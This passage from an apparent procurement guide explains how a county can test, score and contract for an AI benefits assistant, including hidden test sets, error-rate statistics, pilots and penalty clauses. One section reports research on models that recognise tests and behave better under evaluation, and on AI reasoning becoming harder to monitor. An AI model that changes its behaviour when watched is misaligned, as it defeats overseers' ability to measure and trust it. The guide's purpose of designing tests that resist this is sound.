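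Some of these questions matter more than others. Vendors pay for so many tests that rejecting every paid report would leave the county with very little evidence, and good answers to the other questions can make up for vendor payment. It is harder to overlook a test of a different version or use, because even an honest evaluator may have measured something the county is not buying. If the vendor paid for the evaluation, chose the questions and approved the text, the panel should score the report as the vendor's own evidence, even if a third party is named as the evaluator.

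A university tested the privacy of an assistant that Bidder C had built for a public library, and the test meets most of the criteria on this list. Suppose the library paid for the test, and the researchers wrote the attempts themselves, could read the logs, and tested the same release that C is offering the county. Suppose also that C had two weeks to correct factual errors but could not stop publication. The only weakness is that the test covered the library's use of the assistant rather than the county's, so the panel can accept the finding and still give C 5 points instead of 9.

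The safety review of A's rented model has the opposite strengths. The reviewer may have been more expert than the university and had access to confidential material that counties will never see. But the reviewer never tested A's finished assistant, so A still scores 12 for safety unless it can show how the assistant performs.

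## Testing the system before award

The county can test bidder A's finished assistant to find out how it performs. Many buyers settle for a demonstration, in which a salesperson types questions that the vendor has chosen and the assistant gets them all right. Buyers can see the screen and watch the assistant hand a claimant over to a caseworker, but they learn almost nothing about error rates. If an assistant gets 5% of appeal dates wrong and the county picks ten questions at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten answers will be correct, and that chance rises to nearly 100% if the vendor picks the questions.

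In a buyer-controlled test, the county writes the questions, keeps them secret and marks the answers itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at all five federal agencies it studied had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after award. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal test exists yet because AI services vary too much. The county's job is easier because it needs to test only one kind of system for one task, and its caseworkers already know the right answers.

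### The sepsis model that did worse in a hospital's own test

Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

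*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%.

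In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the analysis behind Epic's figure was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the tool with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

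In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it beat the original at every site. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study cannot show how an untuned copy would perform.

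Hospitals needed to check even the better model locally. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The risk score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many patients or overwhelmed its nurses with alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

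A benefits assistant could have the same problem. Bidder B's 1.5% error rate may be accurate for the county that supplied the questions, but this county's letters may put the decision date in a different place.

### Writing the questions

The solicitation already names four harms, so the county knows what to test. Suppose it focuses mostly on wrong appeal dates, and a caseworker draws 600 questions about appeal dates at random from last year's emails and chat logs. Real questions make a better test because invented ones tend to be tidy, while a claimant is more likely to write "got letter tues am i too late". Random selection also makes the test's error rate a fair estimate of the rate in use.

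Some dangerous questions, such as those from claimants who were in hospital when their letter arrived, rarely turn up in a random sample. The county can add 40 of these and report the results separately, because mixing them in would make every assistant look worse than it is.

Two caseworkers then write down the correct answer to each question and the rule behind it. Before the test starts, they should replace any question they can't agree on. If the panel threw out questions after seeing the systems' answers, it could unintentionally help a bidder it liked.

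The 600 questions are a hidden test set, meaning bidders do not see them before the test. Each bidder gets 20 sample questions in the same format, so nobody fails because of a misread file. The county uses 300 questions before award and saves the other 300 for the acceptance test, because a vendor can keep any question its assistant has answered. Preparing 600 questions takes 100 hours at ten minutes each.

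### Running and marking the test

The county gives every bidder the same local rules, five days to load them and the same test week. Each bidder uses the version and settings described in its bid and agrees not to change them until the test ends. The county sends each question from its own account, in a new conversation. It should state in the solicitation what happens if a system crashes, perhaps one retry and then a fail. Otherwise, a bidder that does badly will ask to retake the test.

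A vendor might still cheat by having staff correct the answers or by switching to a more expensive model for the week. The county can make this harder by sending the questions at irregular times and repeating 30 of them later without warning.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question once is reasonable, because most claimants ask only once. Asking 100 questions three times each shows how consistent an assistant is, but it is not as good as asking 300 different questions, since wording that causes an error once will probably cause one again.

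Someone outside the panel should remove the bidders' names, convert the answers to plain text and shuffle them. Two caseworkers then mark every answer separately. At three minutes an answer, marking 900 answers twice takes 90 hours and costs $4,500 at $50 an hour. Preparation and marking together take about 24 of the 30 working days that the county set aside for the whole evaluation. The county would need more time to test the other three harms as thoroughly.

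TAIRC recommends recording the version, dates, prompts, test data, scoring rules and "baseline process", meaning how the office does the job now. To get a baseline, the county could put the same 300 questions to caseworkers who have not seen the answers. An assistant that gets 2% of dates wrong would be an improvement if the caseworkers get 4% wrong, but not if they get 0.5% wrong.

Buyers may not benefit from finding a problem if they don't record it. According to GAO, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing storm damage had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and the agency then kept the vendor for another year.

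### Privacy, equal treatment and pay

Claimants' questions can mention illnesses, debts and family disputes. Deleting the name may not be enough in a small county, where the rest of the story could identify someone. Caseworkers should change the identifying details and then work out the correct answer again, because changing a letter's date by three days can move the deadline onto a public holiday. Bidders, and the companies whose models they rent, should agree not to train on the questions and to delete them after the test and any bid protest.

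*Rating the offered AI systems*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), recommends that buyers consider testing systems on their own data while comparing bids. The buyer can also run a retrospective validation, which checks a system against past cases. The directorate treats the legal grounds for using patient records as a separate matter, and a benefits office should do the same for claimants' files.

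Under the Norwegian guidance, a buyer that has fully tested one supplier's system before the competition must make up for any advantage this gave the supplier. The buyer must give the other suppliers the same knowledge and a similar chance to show what they can do, which often takes a long time. If the county had run a free pilot with bidder A in the spring, A would already know how claimants phrase their questions, so B and C would need to see similar examples and have time to adjust. When a buyer can't test before signing, Helsedirektoratet suggests a clause that allows it to end the contract if the system performs badly on the buyer's data.

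Taking part in the test costs bidders money, which A can afford more easily than C. The pre-rewrite version of FAR's *Source Selection Processes and Techniques* allows sample tasks and other tests in oral presentations but tells officials to consider the cost to small businesses. The county could pay each finalist $5,000, whatever its result, for the right to keep the answers and share them with other counties. US highway agencies often pay stipends to losing bidders on projects that combine design and construction, because those bids are expensive to prepare. The county's lawyers would have to confirm that state law allows such a payment.

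### What a clean test proves

Suppose an assistant answers 300 questions without a single wrong date. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An assistant with an error rate of about 1% has a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, and one with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. After a test of 300 questions with no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. For any test without mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives an approximate limit.

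| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Marking time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 5 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 15,000 hours |

The last row shows the testing needed to support a claim of one error in 100,000, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised. A caseworker would need more than seven years to mark the answers. Even an honest bidder that has tested 2,000 cases cannot know that such a claim is true.

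The limits also apply to subsets of the test questions. If 60 of the 300 questions are in Spanish and the assistant answers them all correctly, its true error rate in Spanish could still be nearly 5%. A county with many Spanish-speaking claimants should include more of their questions than a random sample would contain and report the Spanish results separately.

### Comparing the three bidders

In the invented test, A gives 15 wrong dates, C gives 9 and B gives 6.

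| Bidder | Wrong dates in 300 | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5% | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| B | 6 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| C | 9 | 3% | 1.4% to 5.6% |

The panel can't judge the differences by looking at whether these intervals overlap. It has to calculate an interval for each gap. For two error rates p₁ and p₂ from tests of n cases each, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

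The gap between A and B is 3 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.1 to 5.9, so B is probably better than A, though perhaps only slightly. The gap between C and B is 1 point, with an interval of about −1.5 to 3.5, so the county can't tell which of the two is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 2% and 3%, the county would need about 3,800 questions for each bidder.

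The bidders all answered the same questions, but this formula treats the three tests as if each bidder had answered different ones. Because the questions are the same, the panel can compare two assistants by setting aside any question that both got right or both got wrong and looking only at the rest. Here is one way A's and B's results might overlap.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 284 | 1 |
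| A wrong | 10 | 5 |

The assistants differ on only 11 questions, and B is right on 10 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The interval for the gap narrows to 0.9–5.1 points.

Suppose instead that A and B never failed on the same question. They would then differ on 21 questions, with B right on 15 and A on 6. If A and B were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but the evidence for B is much weaker here, so the panel should keep every bidder's mark on every question.

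Pairing the answers by question still does not reliably show whether B is better than C. Even if they share five failures, they differ on only five questions, and B's four-to-one advantage on those could easily be luck.

B charges $140,000 a year more than C. If claimants ask 10,000 questions about appeal dates a year and the 1-point gap is real, choosing B would prevent 100 wrong dates a year, at $1,400 each. But the interval from the simple formula ranges from 350 fewer wrong dates with B to 150 more. The official who makes the award could better justify the decision by citing the tests of the other harms, including urgent cases, where C had no results of its own.

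Fixed cut-offs can make a small difference look large. Under the scoring table described earlier, an error rate of up to 2% earns 10 points and one of up to 5% earns 5, so B would score five points more than C because of a difference of three answers. If the solicitation had instead deducted two points from 10 for each percentage point of errors, B would get 6, C 4 and A 0.

A also only just met the 5% error limit, and one more wrong date would have eliminated it. An assistant with a true error rate of 6% has more than a 25% chance of passing this test, while one with a true rate of 4% has about a 15% chance of failing. The county could reduce both risks by publishing a rule that any bidder near the limit must answer another 300 questions.

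Because most answers are correct, wrongly failing even a small share of them can noticeably inflate a vendor's error rate. Suppose the caseworkers miss one in ten wrong dates and mark 2% of correct answers as wrong. B's 6 errors would appear as about 11, and A's 15 as about 19. B's measured rate would be nearly double its true rate, and B could lose the contract if it had promised 2%. A third person should check every answer that either marker failed, plus a random sample of those that both passed.

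### Paid pilots

A pilot uses the system on real work for weeks or months, so it can expose problems that a list of questions misses. It can also be one phase of an acquisition. GAO reports that Maven, a US defence programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, awarded fairly small contracts to several vendors to test their products before it committed to larger contracts.

The US Department of Health and Human Services planned something similar this year. Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) describes a June solicitation for fixed-price pilots with several vendors, each with up to 1,000 users and an option to grow to 10,000. Before signing a larger contract, the department wanted evidence it could not get from "paper market research alone."

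That plan would show how staff use the tools, but it would not alone measure how often the tools are wrong. The department also wanted new models as soon as commercial customers got them, which suits staff who want the best tools but means a vendor could change its model halfway through the comparison. A buyer mainly interested in safety should freeze the model version or restart the error count after every change.

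The safest pilot for the county is one in which claimants never see the assistants' answers. Caseworkers reply as usual while A, B and C each draft an answer to the same question in the background. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study similarly ran Epic's old model silently after the new one had started sending the alerts. Because every assistant gets the same questions, the county can still compare the answers in pairs.

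Six weeks of the silent pilot would yield about 1,150 questions about appeal dates, and one person would need about 170 hours to mark all three answers to each. Even then, a 1-point gap between B and C would have an interval of about −0.3 to 2.3 by the simple formula. The silent pilot also can't show whether claimants would check the date on their letter, so the county might follow it with a short trial in which a caseworker approves each answer before it goes out.

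A pilot is worth paying for only if the buyer is prepared to reject the system afterwards. In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. The tool had not yet gone into full use, and officials had decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. A county running a six-week pilot of an assistant, for example, should write down in advance what result would end the pilot, because staff may be reluctant to give up on the assistant after that much work.

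### What tests miss

Rare harms are the hardest to find, as the table of clean trials shows. If an assistant mixes up two claimants' files once in 20,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations will almost certainly miss it. The county would do better to ask how the system keeps files apart and have the borrowed specialist try to break that safeguard. An assistant without access to case files can't disclose their contents.

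Misuse is different from ordinary error because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 0.4% of attempts to get another claimant's details succeed. Someone who makes 500 independent attempts then has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true risk may be higher. Testers should have time to adapt their attempts, and the county should check whether the system blocks an account after repeated attempts.

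Errors are more likely in long tasks because each step can go wrong. The county's assistant only answers questions, but the vendor may later offer an agent that collects documents, fills in the form and files the appeal. If the agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete only about 82% of appeals correctly. Testing single answers wouldn't reveal this, so the county should test whole appeals before it turns on the agent.

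### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one setting, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

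Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. OpenAI published the work, and a finding that models are safer in real use than in tests is convenient for a developer. But a further experiment helps to explain the gap. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made it do much better if the stated aim was correct and much worse if it was wrong.

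The two results may be consistent, because peralice's prompt included a line stating that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its aim. The practical lesson for the county is to write test questions that look like ordinary ones. A prompt that begins "Privacy test 14" reveals far more than a question from a claimant asking about a neighbour's payments.

Models from more than one company can recognise tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found test recognition in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that a bidder might build on. Developers' own figures can be hard to use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test recognition affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to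 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Some models produce reasoning text before they answer, and a specialist might check it for signs that the model recognised the test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, however, and the check may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

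An assistant that behaves better when it recognises a test is probably a smaller problem for appeal dates than for privacy or cheating, because recognising the test won't give it the right date if it lacks the right rule. The county can check by comparing the error rate in the test with the rate on real questions in the silent pilot. If an assistant gets 2% of answers wrong in the test and 6% in the pilot, the county should rely on the pilot's rate, whatever caused the difference.

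### Sharing tests between buyers

Few small offices can spare 24 working days to test one harm. Counties in the same state apply many of the same benefit rules, so a state agency or purchasing cooperative could keep a shared set of 2,000 questions. It could then draw 300 at random for each purchase. At ten minutes a question and $50 an hour, the set would cost about $17,000, or just over $400 per county if 40 counties shared it. Each county would then add some questions about its own letters and offices.

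The main danger is that vendors will collect the questions as they compete in one county after another. The cooperative should retire questions after a few uses and mix new ones into every test. If an assistant gets 1% of the old questions wrong and 5% of the equally difficult new ones, its vendor has probably trained or adjusted it using the old ones.

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a shared platform for US federal agencies. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) says agencies can use it to try leading models before they choose one, with no up-front cost. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies had joined and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). GSA was also preparing to recover its costs starting in fiscal 2027, so agencies may have to pay.

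GSA officials told GAO that they were putting several AI products through reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi. They also repeat performance tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to help with evaluation on USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

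NIST began another testing programme in July 2026. It grades AI models on data exclusive to the programme, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This should make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the programme's first subjects, so a benefits office may have to wait a long time for anything relevant.

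USAi is a service for federal agencies, so the county can't plan on using it. Even with access, the county would learn more about the models that A, B and C rent than about their finished assistants.

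## Contract terms and checks after award

Suppose the county chooses bidder B, which promised an error rate of no more than 2% and whose assistant gave 6 wrong appeal dates in 300 test answers. The assistant that answers claimants in autumn may differ from the one that passed the test in spring, so the county needs contract terms that let it check whether B is keeping its promise and make breaking it expensive.

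The same terms can make the bids more truthful. If a bidder expects the county to measure its error rate and withhold money when the rate is too high, it is better off stating a rate it can meet. The county should therefore publish the draft contract with the solicitation, so that bidders see the terms before they write their bids.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose bidder A would lose the competition if it told the truth, but would win it by overclaiming and make a profit of $200,000. Call that gain G. Let p be the chance that the county detects the false claim and acts on it, and let F be what A then loses. Overclaiming earns A, on average,

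G − pF

while telling the truth earns it nothing. Overclaiming therefore stops paying when

pF ≥ G, or F ≥ G/p

The economist Gary Becker analysed punishment in much this way in 1968. If the county relies on complaints, its chance of catching the false claim may be only 25%, and the penalty then has to be $800,000. If the county tests the assistant and has an 80% chance of catching the claim, a $250,000 penalty is enough.

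F includes everything A loses when the county catches it, such as refunded fees, damages and profit on later contracts, so it doesn't have to be a fine. US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far larger than the buyer's likely loss, and English courts ask whether the sum is out of proportion to the buyer's legitimate interests. A county would struggle to collect $800,000 for errors that cost it and its claimants $100,000, so it has more to gain from raising p than from raising F.

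The vendor's gain also grows the longer a false claim goes unnoticed. At $200,000 a year, the gain reaches $1 million after five years, and with an 80% chance of detection at the end, the penalty would have to be $1.25 million to offset it. Testing every year keeps the gain close to one year's profit.

The formula assumes that the company acts as a single calculating person, but a salesperson who earns a commission when the contract is awarded and changes jobs before the first test has little reason to care about F.

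### Caps, insolvency and reluctance to switch

Vendors' standard terms usually cap their liability, often at the fees for some recent period. A cap of six months' fees would be about $500,000 for the county's assistant. With a 25% chance of detection, that cap deters only overclaims worth up to $125,000 to the vendor. The county could accept the vendor's general cap and negotiate a higher one for the safety promises alone.

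A company also can't lose more than it owns. If bidder C has $150,000 in assets and the county has an 80% chance of catching a false claim, C's expected loss is at most $120,000, however large the penalty in its contract. Raising the penalty above $150,000 would have no effect on C, but it might scare off B, which has more to lose, and leave the county with the bidders least able to pay.

The most common problem may be that the buyer is reluctant to enforce the contract. Once caseworkers depend on an assistant, replacing it means another competition and months of disruption. If the county would detect a false claim 80% of the time but enforce the contract in only half of those cases, the probability of a penalty (p) falls to 40%, and the penalty has to double to $500,000 to deter the vendor equally. Acea, the Italian utility, had penalties in its contracts for years and never enforced them.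 The first consequence should therefore be automatic, such as a reduction in the next invoice, so that no official has to start a dispute to obtain it.

### Warranties and the acceptance test

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, with a remedy if it isn't. The county should write every claim that earned points into the contract as a warranty. Otherwise, a standard clause making the signed document the entire agreement may exclude whatever the vendor wrote in its bid, and under another the vendor may supply the product "as is". The contract should also state that the warranties override the vendor's standard terms.

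For appeal dates, the warranty might read: "The assistant will give a wrong appeal date in no more than 2% of answers to claimants' written questions in English and Spanish. The county will choose the questions and keep them secret, and two caseworkers will mark each answer." Errors caused by an outdated rule that the county supplied should not count against B.

The acceptance test uses the 300 questions that the county saved from its hidden test set. B has to pass before claimants use the assistant and before the county pays the first invoice. If the pass mark were six errors, or 2%, an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would fail 39% of tests by chance. The county could instead allow up to ten errors and confirm any failure with a second set of 300 questions.

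| True error rate | Chance of failing one test | Chance of failing both |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 29% | 9% |
| 5% | 89% | 79% |

If the vendor has promised 2% and delivers 5%, requiring two failures gives the county a detection rate almost as high as the 80% in the earlier calculation. It also makes tough terms much cheaper for honest bidders. With one test and an $800,000 penalty, a vendor that delivers exactly 2% should expect to lose about $33,000 by bad luck and will probably add that to its price. With two tests and a $250,000 penalty, the expected loss is about $400.

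The same rule misses most small overclaims. If a vendor promises a rate of 2% and delivers 3%, a more suitable remedy is to reduce the price for each percentage point above the promised rate, measured over a full year of marked answers. With 1,200 answers, the county would know the rate to within about one percentage point.

If the vendor's assistant fails the test, the contract can allow one repair and one retest. Unlimited retries would be a mistake, because an assistant with a 5% error rate has about an even chance of passing at least one of six tests.

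### Repeat tests and changes to the model

After acceptance, B could switch to a cheaper model to save money, or the company that rents B the model could replace it. The county can check for both by marking a random sample of real answers every quarter. For 300 answers, working out the correct dates and marking each answer twice takes about 80 hours and costs $4,000, or $16,000 a year. This takes a noticeable amount of caseworkers' time but costs only about 1.6% of the assistant's price.

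Using real conversations helps because neither the vendor nor the model can identify which ones the county will mark. But the questions change with the seasons and the rules, so the error rate may rise even if the assistant has not changed. Adding 50 hidden questions that stay the same every quarter would help distinguish changes in the assistant from changes in the questions.

The contract should also require notice of any material change, meaning a change to the model, its settings or its safeguards large enough to make earlier evidence unreliable. It is better to list events that always require notice, such as a new model version, rewritten instructions or a disabled filter, than to let vendors decide which changes qualify, as they will want to. If vendors decide, one that never tests for harm can honestly report that it knows of no harmful change.

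Notice is only useful if the county has time to test the replacement. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a recent example of how little time there may be. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November, 61 days later. If a vendor took a week to pass that on, the county would have 54 days to test the successor, agree on any repairs and decide whether to keep the assistant. Zava recommends asking which address the buyer can call to reach the new model while the old one is still running, then testing both on the same cases.

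### Holding back payment and leaving

The simplest protection against liability caps, insolvency and slow courts is to withhold part of the payment. The county could pay 75% of each monthly invoice and release the rest at the end of the year if the assistant has performed as the vendor promised. By then the county would hold $250,000, which matches the penalty needed when detection is 80% likely. After the first month it would hold only about $21,000, so withholding gives little protection against an early failure.

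Holding back money is harder on a small firm. If C had to borrow the withheld amount at 12% interest, it would pay about $15,000 over the year and would raise its price to cover this. A bank guarantee for the same amount may be cheaper for some firms, but a bank may refuse to guarantee a firm as new as C.

The contract should let the county switch off the assistant as soon as a serious privacy failure occurs, without waiting for the annual payment, and stop paying while it is off. This right is more credible if the county still has enough caseworkers who know how to do the job without the assistant. For a longer failure, the county needs to be able to end the contract and take its records in a usable format. If state law permits, it could ask the runner-up to keep its offer open for the first few months of the contract.

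At the end of each year, someone should write a one-page record of the promised and measured error rates, the version tested and how the vendor responded to failures. The contract must allow the county to share this record, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep the next buyer from seeing it. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 makes part of this compulsory. Authorities must set at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and publish the results at least once a year. They must also publish a notice when a breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement.

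### GSA's clause for AI contracts

US federal agencies now have a standard clause that covers several of these steps. GSA issued it in autumn 2026 as a class deviation, a temporary departure from its own acquisition regulation. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that a deviation remains in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officers can also add new terms to an existing contract, but only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return. A county that forgets to include a right to test in its contract would probably also have to give the vendor something to add it later.

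*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the model's answers less truthful. The government can suspend use "at any time". If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order.

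The government can test the system as its own staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. This matters because a vendor might otherwise offer a separate copy for testing. The contractor must also make reasonable efforts to provide a successor model for 30 days before it replaces a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. As Zava points out, "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and the seven days for reporting a harmful change start only when the contractor identifies the change. The county should not copy that starting point.

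Resellers have weaker duties. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. All three of the county's bidders rent their models, so these weaker duties would apply to each of them.

GSA published two drafts before the final text. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. In June, GSA asked for comments on the second in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) before deciding whether to proceed by deviation or formal rulemaking.

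| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal the method | At any time, but the government must explain an adverse finding of bias | Right to automated assessments kept |
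| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Contractor must ensure compliance | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

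All three versions included the seven-day notice. The March draft also barred systems from refusing requests based on the vendor's own discretionary policies, which might have forced vendors to switch off some safeguards for government users. GSA dropped this provision in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

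The June draft also made the contractor liable for removal costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) called the combination of notice, repair and disclosure a meaningful improvement for contractors. This approach seems fair to honest vendors and seems to put little burden on the government, provided the government can suspend the system while it waits for the repair.

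According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause also requires contractors to report material violations of it within 72 hours, and it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those that users accept by clicking a button.

### Objections to the clause

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them about responsibility for other companies' models. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs such models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of such a system. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued that contractors can answer only for what they control and warned of a "chilling effect".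 BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause to apply only to companies that develop language models, with an exception for firms that build and run custom systems for the government.

The argument about control is strong for some duties, because a reseller can't change how a provider trained its model or force the provider to reveal each step of its processing. The argument is much weaker for results, which B can improve by adding a check or renting a different model. If B can't promise anything about the results, the county had no reason to give B points for them.

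Nvidia objected to the June draft's requirement that contractors pass duties on to the companies that publish open models, since a publisher may never see government data or even know that a contractor is using its model. GSA largely accepted the objection. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, and Will notes that foreign-control rules no longer extend to fully open models. That exception doesn't cover models whose publishers release only the weights.

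Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. PSC (2026), the contractors' trade group, welcomed several of the June revisions but asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. Both have a stake in the outcome, and a company risks little by threatening to leave during a consultation. Still, a small county has far less bargaining power than GSA and could easily lose two of its three bidders.

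The final version pleased several critics. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a significant improvement" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The article's title quotes Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University, who was reacting to the near-disappearance of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". She considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

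Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements but believes parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector. McSherry's complaint would apply to any vague measure. By contrast, a vendor can prepare for a secret test of appeal dates because it knows what counts as a wrong date, even if it doesn't know the questions.

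In terms of the deterrence formula, the clause raises the chance of detection more than it raises the penalty. On a $1 million order, 25% is $250,000, which is the penalty needed when detection is 80% likely. But the vendor would owe only the actual cost of removing the system, which may be much lower. Other remedies for breach of contract may add to the total. The clause also sets no maximum error rate, so an agency that wants one has to write it into the order.

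### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The full version is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that decides who gets public benefits. A lighter version is for other systems, which might include an assistant that only answers questions.

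The full version deals mainly with how the vendor builds and documents the system. The vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and correct the system if it stops complying. The buyer can audit the vendor, and the parties describe the expected accuracy in an annex. GSA's clause is more useful to a buyer whose system is already running, because it lets the buyer run automated tests and suspend use.

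The county could take the logging terms and accuracy annex from the EU clauses and the testing and suspension terms from GSA's, but it would have to write the rest itself. The EU clauses deliberately leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. If that contract were weak, the vendor would have detailed duties but no agreed consequence for breaching them.

### Liability for false statements in bids

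A vendor that lied to win a contract may owe far more than the contract specifies. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The Act can apply when a false statement in a bid won the contract, even if the later invoices were accurate. Many states have similar laws, some of which cover claims for county money.

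The Act raises the chance of detection as well as the penalty. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer at bidder A may know the assistant's true error rate years before the county could discover it.

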